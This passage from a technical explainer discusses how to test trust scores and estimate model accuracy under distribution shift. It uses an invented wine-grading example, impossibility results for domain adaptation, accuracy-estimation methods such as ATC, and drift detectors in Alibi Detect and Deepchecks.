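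How well a probe transfers to another dataset also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) transferred probes between three datasets. For a Llama model, the probes' accuracy beat always guessing the more common outcome by 18.9 percentage points on their own dataset and by 15.2 points after transfer. For Gemma and Qwen models, transferred probes did worse than that guess on average.

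The evidence suggests that narrow training causes much of the poor transfer between factual tasks. There is much less evidence for a signal that covers both factual recall and multi-step mathematics. These probe experiments all used models whose activations outside researchers can access, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial models.

Azizian and colleagues also found that activations from most tasks form separate clusters, so distance may still be useful even if the language model's training data is secret. A developer has the questions used to fit the probe and can measure how far a new question's activations are from theirs. A large distance would suggest a shift from the data the probe was fitted on. Schultz and colleagues similarly used low density to identify where an ensemble's uncertainty estimates had become unreliable. The probe may still work after such a shift,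 since for gpt-oss-20b the probe fitted on TriviaQA did as well on GSM8K as the one fitted on GSM8K.

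## How to test a trust score under shift, and what no test can show

A trust score should fall as the model's expected error rises, and it should stay the same when a shift does not increase that error. A good test checks both properties and compares the score with simpler ones. But even a perfect result covers only the shifts in the test. Without some assumption about how outcomes relate to inputs, nobody can guarantee that a score will work on the next shift.

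### Why falling with distance is not enough

Let e(x) be the model's expected error over the possible outcomes at input x. An ideal score would equal −e(x). It would rank predictions as well as the randomness in the outcomes allows, and its average would fall by the same amount as the average error rose. If the data moved to unfamiliar inputs that the model predicts equally well, the average score would not change.

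Distance from the training data isn't a reliable trust score by itself, because a model can be accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a wine's grade changes linearly with its alcohol content, and the model has learned this relationship. Its predictions for wines stronger than any in the training data may then be as accurate as the rest. If the score falls for those wines, people will check good predictions unnecessarily. A test with only harmful shifts can't reveal this fault, because errors are larger on every set of unfamiliar inputs in it.

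### A test procedure

The developer should fix the model, the score, the scaling of the features and the acceptance threshold before looking at any shifted data. The test then needs four kinds of data, all with known outcomes:

| Test data | Example for a model trained on white wines | What a good score does |
|---|---|---|
| Control set | held-out whites with no copies in the training set | has the same average as on the whites used to choose the threshold |
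| Natural shift | reds, or whites from another region | falls if the error is larger |
| Induced shift in steps | whites with every sulfur dioxide reading raised by 10, 20, 40 and 80% | falls further at each step that raises the error |
| Harmless shift | whites resampled so that strong wines are more common, if this leaves the error unchanged | stays the same |

The steps show whether the score starts to fall before the errors become serious or only afterwards. The natural shift is needed because altering the data can raise distance and error together almost automatically. The developer has to use the outcomes to confirm which shifts are harmful. The real white-to-red split may belong in the last row, since it seems to leave the squared error almost unchanged.

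The developer then takes these measurements:

1. For the level test, compare each set's average score and average error with those of the control set.
2. For the ranking test, measure how well the score orders the errors within each set. Pooling the sets would reward a score that only distinguishes one set from another.
3. At the fixed threshold, record the share of predictions accepted and the error among them.
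4. Repeat all of this, on the same cases, for distance alone and for the model's own confidence.
5. Compute confidence intervals by resampling the test cases, and repeat the test with models trained from different random starts. When comparing two scores, compute an interval for the difference between them, because they share the same cases.

### The procedure on eight red wines

In this invented example, a model trained on whites has a mean absolute error of 0.60 of a grade on 1,000 held-out whites, and their average trust score is 0.80. The developer accepts predictions with a score of at least 0.50, and the accepted whites have a mean error of 0.50. The model then predicts the grades of eight reds:

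| Wine | Trust score | Distance from the nearest whites | Spread of an ensemble's predictions | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | 1.6 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.46 | 1.4 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.42 | 2.2 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| E | 0.38 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| F | 0.34 | 1.8 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| G | 0.30 | 2.4 | 0.32 | 1.1 |
| H | 0.26 | 2.6 | 0.44 | 1.8 |

In the level test, the average score falls from 0.80 to 0.40 on reds, and the mean error rises from 0.60 to 1.00. But the 95% confidence interval for the mean error on reds is 0.59 to 1.41, so eight wines are not quite enough to establish that the model does worse on reds. With 50 reds that varied as much, the interval would be about 0.86 to 1.14.

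In the ranking test, the correlation between the trust score and error is −0.86 (interval roughly −0.97 to −0.39). Distance alone gets −0.74 and the ensemble's spread gets −0.44, with both signs reversed so that higher values mean more trust. The trust score clearly does better than chance, but its 0.12 lead over distance alone could easily be luck.

With the threshold fixed, only wines A and B pass. Their mean error is 0.55, close to the 0.50 for accepted white wines, but the system now rejects six of the eight wines.

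Two changes to the example show how the level test differs from the ranking test. The first keeps the scores the same but has the model rate every red exactly one grade too high. The second keeps the original errors and raises every score by 0.40.

| | Original example | Constant error of one grade | Scores 0.40 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in average score | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Correlation with error | −0.86 | undefined | −0.86 |
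| Wines accepted | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Mean error of accepted wines | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the error is constant, the scores fall as they should, but the ranking test can't show this because no order of eight equal errors is better than any other. A researcher who gets a weak ranking result should therefore check how much the errors vary before concluding that the score is at fault.

With higher scores, the average score is the same as on whites, so the level test detects nothing. The ranking is as good as before, but the old threshold now accepts every red, and the accepted predictions have twice the error of those accepted on whites.

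### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose a score passes every test above. The following argument shows why it could still fail on new data:

1. Fix the training data, the model and a set of test inputs without outcomes.
2. Imagine two worlds that share all of these and differ only in the outcomes of the test inputs.
3. The developer computes the score from what the worlds share, so every prediction gets the same score in both.
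4. Let the errors be small in one world and large in the other. High scores mislead where the errors are large, and low scores raise a false alarm where they are small.

Rankings have the same problem. Suppose the tasters' grades produce the errors in the table in one world and the same errors in reverse order in the other, so that A has an error of 1.8 and H has 0.4. The correlation is −0.86 in one world and +0.86 in the other. The argument does not depend on how the score works, so it applies to any score, and more unlabeled data would not help.

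One of the worlds may be far-fetched. The relation between chemistry and taste is unlikely to change in just the way that would make a particular score fail, which is why trust scores often work in practice. But calling a world far-fetched is a judgment about how outcomes behave, and the developer has to supply it because the unlabeled data don't contain it.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that assuming covariate shift, where the relation between input and outcome stays the same, is not enough to guarantee low error on new inputs. In one construction, the training inputs are the odd multiples of a tiny number and the new inputs are the even multiples, so the two sets are close together but do not overlap. Every odd multiple has the label 0, while the even multiples are all labeled 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. Both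 worlds satisfy covariate shift, since a single rule can treat odd and even multiples differently. Any classifier's error rates on the new inputs in the two worlds add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or higher.

The construction is artificial, but real data have a milder version of the problem. A new wine almost never matches a training wine on all 11 measurements. So assuming that the relation is unchanged tells us little unless we also assume that similar wines get similar grades.

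Ben-David and colleagues' theorem is about learning a classifier, but it also applies to detecting errors. With two classes, perfect error detection is as hard as perfect classification, because if a score perfectly separated right predictions from wrong ones, reversing the wrong ones would give every correct label.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for accuracy. Even with full knowledge of the training distribution and the distribution of new inputs, no one can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data unless assumptions about the shift leave only one possible p(y|x) for that data. If two versions are possible, a classifier could predict 0 wherever label 1 is more likely under the first version than under the second, and 1 wherever label 1 is less likely. Its error would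 be higher under the first version, and the available data cannot show which version is true.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to prediction sets, which list several possible labels when a classifier is unsure. The goal is for the set to include the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%, for each class separately. The paper constructs two situations that require different sets but can't be told apart without new labels. A method that meets the target in both must return unnecessarily large sets in one. Listing every label would always meet the target, but it would be as useless as a trust score that is always zero.

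### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

These assumptions are each enough to estimate or limit the error without new labels:

| Assumption | What it allows | What unlabeled data can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, and every kind of new input also occurs in the training distribution | weighting each held-out error by p_new(x)/p_old(x) | that the relation is unchanged |
| Label shift, and the classes' inputs differ enough to work out the new class frequencies | weighting each held-out error by p_new(y)/p_old(y) | that each class looks the same as before |
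| The input distributions are similar, and one classifier in a limited family does well on both | a limit on how much the error can change | that such a classifier exists |

The estimated error rate depends on whether we assume covariate shift or label shift. In the earlier example of coughing and infection, 20% of people are infected, and a model that predicts infection for everyone who coughs has an error rate of 10%. In new data without diagnoses, the share who cough has risen from 26% to 50%. Under covariate shift, 69% of those who cough are still infected, and the error rate rises to 17%. Under label shift, half the population is now infected, and the error rate is still 10%. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that a method that is right under one assumption must be wrong under the other.

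A wrong choice can do a lot of harm. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks that cannot be told apart without labels for the new inputs. Weighting the training data toward those inputs cuts the error rate from 100% to almost zero in one task and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other.

The limit in the last row of the table is λ + d. λ is the lowest total error that a single classifier in the family can achieve on the two distributions, and d measures how differently the distributions weight the regions where classifiers in the family disagree. If λ is 0.04 and d is 0.06, a model with an error rate of 5% on the old data has an error rate of at most 15% on the new data (5% + 4% + 6%). The developer can estimate d from unlabeled inputs, but *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that estimating λ generally requires labels from the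 new distribution.

Some researchers have looked for weaker assumptions. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) lets the inputs of each class change, as long as they change by the same factor in every class. It also assumes that no class disappears and that no class's inputs look like a blend of the others'. But Ben-David and Urner find in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

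When the new inputs lie outside the training data, the assumptions can even become meaningless. For reds with more sulphates than any white, there may be no white-wine relation to compare with the red one. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition of concept shift fails in such cases. They propose a replacement based on optimal transport, which pairs points in one distribution with points in the other, and show how to estimate it from samples.

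### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer who can't identify individual errors may still want to know how accurate the model is on a whole batch of new data. Garg and colleagues propose Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). It takes three steps:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution.
2. Choose a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out predictions above it equals that accuracy.
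3. Use the share of new predictions above the threshold as the estimate of accuracy on the new data.

If the classifier is right on 90% of held-out photos, the threshold is set so that 90% of those photos score above it. If 75% of the new photos score above the threshold, the estimated accuracy on them is 75%.

The estimate can be right even when the confidence score makes many mistakes. Suppose that out of 100 new photos, 75 are above the threshold, including 10 that the classifier got wrong, and 25 are below it, including 10 that it got right. The mistakes cancel, so the estimated accuracy and the true accuracy are both 75%. An accurate estimate for a batch is therefore weak evidence that the score can find individual errors. The estimate fails when the mistakes stop canceling, for example when a shift makes the classifier confidently wrong.

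The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. The average confidence method uses the classifier's mean confidence as its estimate, and the disagreement method bases its estimate on how often two networks trained from different random starts give different answers. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 group ImageNet's classes into broader categories. The last column gives a rough estimate of how many randomly chosen examples someone would have to label to match ATC's average gap, for a classifier that is 50% accurate. More accurate classifiers would need fewer.

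| Test data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC | Labels that match ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 2,500 |
| MNIST network, other digit datasets | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 | 130 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 110 |
| Living-17, familiar sub-classes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 | 90 |
| Living-17, new sub-classes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 | 12 |
| Nonliving-26, new sub-classes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 | 5 |

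ATC did better than both rivals on all of these. But the information it provided varied from the equivalent of about 2,500 labels to about five. It was least useful when the new data contained kinds of object missing from the training set, which is a common type of natural shift. A developer who doesn't know which row a new shift resembles can't tell how far to trust the estimate.

Labels from earlier shifts help only partly. Garg and colleagues used labeled shifts with familiar sub-classes to correct a rival method based on average confidence, then tested it on Living-17's new sub-classes. The correction reduced that method's gap from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's gap was 10.2 points without any correction.

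Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, estimate accuracy from how strongly training on guessed labels would change the network's last layer. They use the model's own prediction as the label where it is confident and a random label elsewhere. A larger change suggests lower accuracy. They report better results than eight competing methods across 11 benchmarks. However, they state that the method assumes mistakes occur mostly where confidence is low, and a shift that produces confident mistakes would break this assumption.

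*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume p(y|x) stays the same. It considers settings where the population changes and data faults appear at the same time. For example, a hospital might start treating older patients in the same month that a sensor begins to misread. A method designed for only one of these changes could give a poor estimate.

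### Detecting drift from the model's uncertainty

A drift detector checks only whether the new data differ from the old, which is a simpler task than ATC's. Many detectors compare the inputs directly, so they flag harmless shifts. Others compare the model's uncertainty on each dataset, which is meant to limit alarms to shifts that affect its performance.

*Model uncertainty based drift detection on CIFAR-10 and Wine-Quality datasets*, a worked example for the Alibi Detect software package, does this with the wine data. It trains a network on 799 red wines, keeps 400 reds as a reference set, and tests the detector on another 400 reds and all 4,898 white wines. The uncertainty for each wine is the spread of 100 predictions made with dropout. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, compares the test wines' uncertainties with those of the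 reference set.

The detector raised no alarm for the held-out reds (p = 0.23) and a clear one for the whites (p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰). The alarm was justified, because the model's mean squared error was 0.55 on the reds and 0.94 on the whites, after reversing the example's division of grades by 8. Always predicting the average white grade would have given a lower error on the whites, 0.78.

The example is a level test with a proper control set, but the result is weaker than the p-value suggests. The test reacts to any difference in uncertainty, including a fall, and the example doesn't report the direction. With this many wines, a gap of about 7 percentage points between the distributions is enough to trigger an alarm. The p-value for the whites implies a gap of about 18 points. That difference is real, but we can't tell much from it about how much the error increased.

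The same page also includes a shift that lowered accuracy only slightly. An image classifier was right on 92.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photos, 63.4% of those with motion blur and 89.1% of those with altered brightness. The detector raised an alarm for the blur but not for the brightness (p = 0.11), which Alibi Detect presents as correct behavior. But altering the brightness raised the error rate from 7.2% to 10.9%, which is about 50% more mistakes. Whether that increase is harmless depends on how serious a mistake is, and the developer should decide this before running the test.

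Another software package, Deepchecks, monitors the Trust Score of Jiang and colleagues. Its *Trust Score Comparison* describes an alert that triggers when the mean score falls by more than a set percentage, 20% by default, between the training data and new data. In its demonstration on breast cancer data, altering one feature in 80 test cases lowered the mean by 21%, and several performance measures also fell.

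Deepchecks says that comparing trust scores can detect concept drift, but its demonstration altered the inputs. If only the relation between the inputs and the diagnosis had changed, the scores would have been identical. Comparing new data with the training data is also risky, because the score may be higher on the training data even without a shift. Alibi Detect warns about this and tells users to keep the reference set separate from the training set.

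### What a few labels add

Labels from the new distribution can distinguish cases that no amount of unlabeled data can. If a classifier is either right on every new input or wrong on every one, a single label is enough to tell which. Realistic differences in accuracy take more labels, but often not many.

For example, suppose a model trained on white wines overestimates every red wine by 0.38 of a grade, which explains all of its extra error on reds. The remaining errors would have a standard deviation of about 0.65, so testing the model on 23 randomly chosen reds with known grades would give an 80% chance of detecting the bias. Subtracting the model's average error on 25 such wines from its predictions would then reduce its squared error on reds from 0.57 to about 0.44, compared with 0.42 for a model trained on reds.

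Checking a trust score takes more labels than checking the model's average error. If the true correlation between score and error is −0.34, the RETRO-score's average on the wine data, the developer needs about 65 labeled cases for an 80% chance of showing that the two are correlated at all. To check a threshold, the developer can label just the predictions it accepts. If 59 of these, chosen at random, are all correct, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of accepted predictions are wrong.

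Separate guarantees for every class require many more labels. With Han and colleagues' method, the developer needs at least 57 labels per class if there are ten classes, the target is 90% for each, and the whole result must hold with 95% confidence. If a class has fewer labels, the method has to include it in every prediction set. More precise thresholds require even more labels, about four times as many to halve the tolerated error.

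Developers can also use new labels to build a better score. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use part of a labeled sample from the new distribution to train an audit model, which predicts when the old classifier will be wrong. Its inputs can include the classifier's confidence, distances from the training data and existing trust scores, so the new labels determine how much weight each one gets. They use the rest of the sample to determine how large the prediction sets should be.

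Zhou and colleagues tested an audit model on tissue images, 90% from the hospital that supplied the training data and 10% from another. The standard method's prediction sets included the right answer 90% of the time overall, but noticeably less often on images where the classifier was unreliable. With the audit model, the sets included the right answer more often on those images and stayed small. Zhou and colleagues used between 200 and 5,000 labels in their experiments, and warn that a good audit model can be hard to train with very few.

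A developer with fewer labels can combine them with the old training data. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010) shows how to weight each source based on the amount of data and how much the distributions differ.

New labels become outdated if the data shift again. An alarm from a drift detector is a good reason to collect more, but a developer who collects labels only after an alarm will miss concept shifts that leave the inputs unchanged. Labeling a small random sample at regular intervals would catch these as well.
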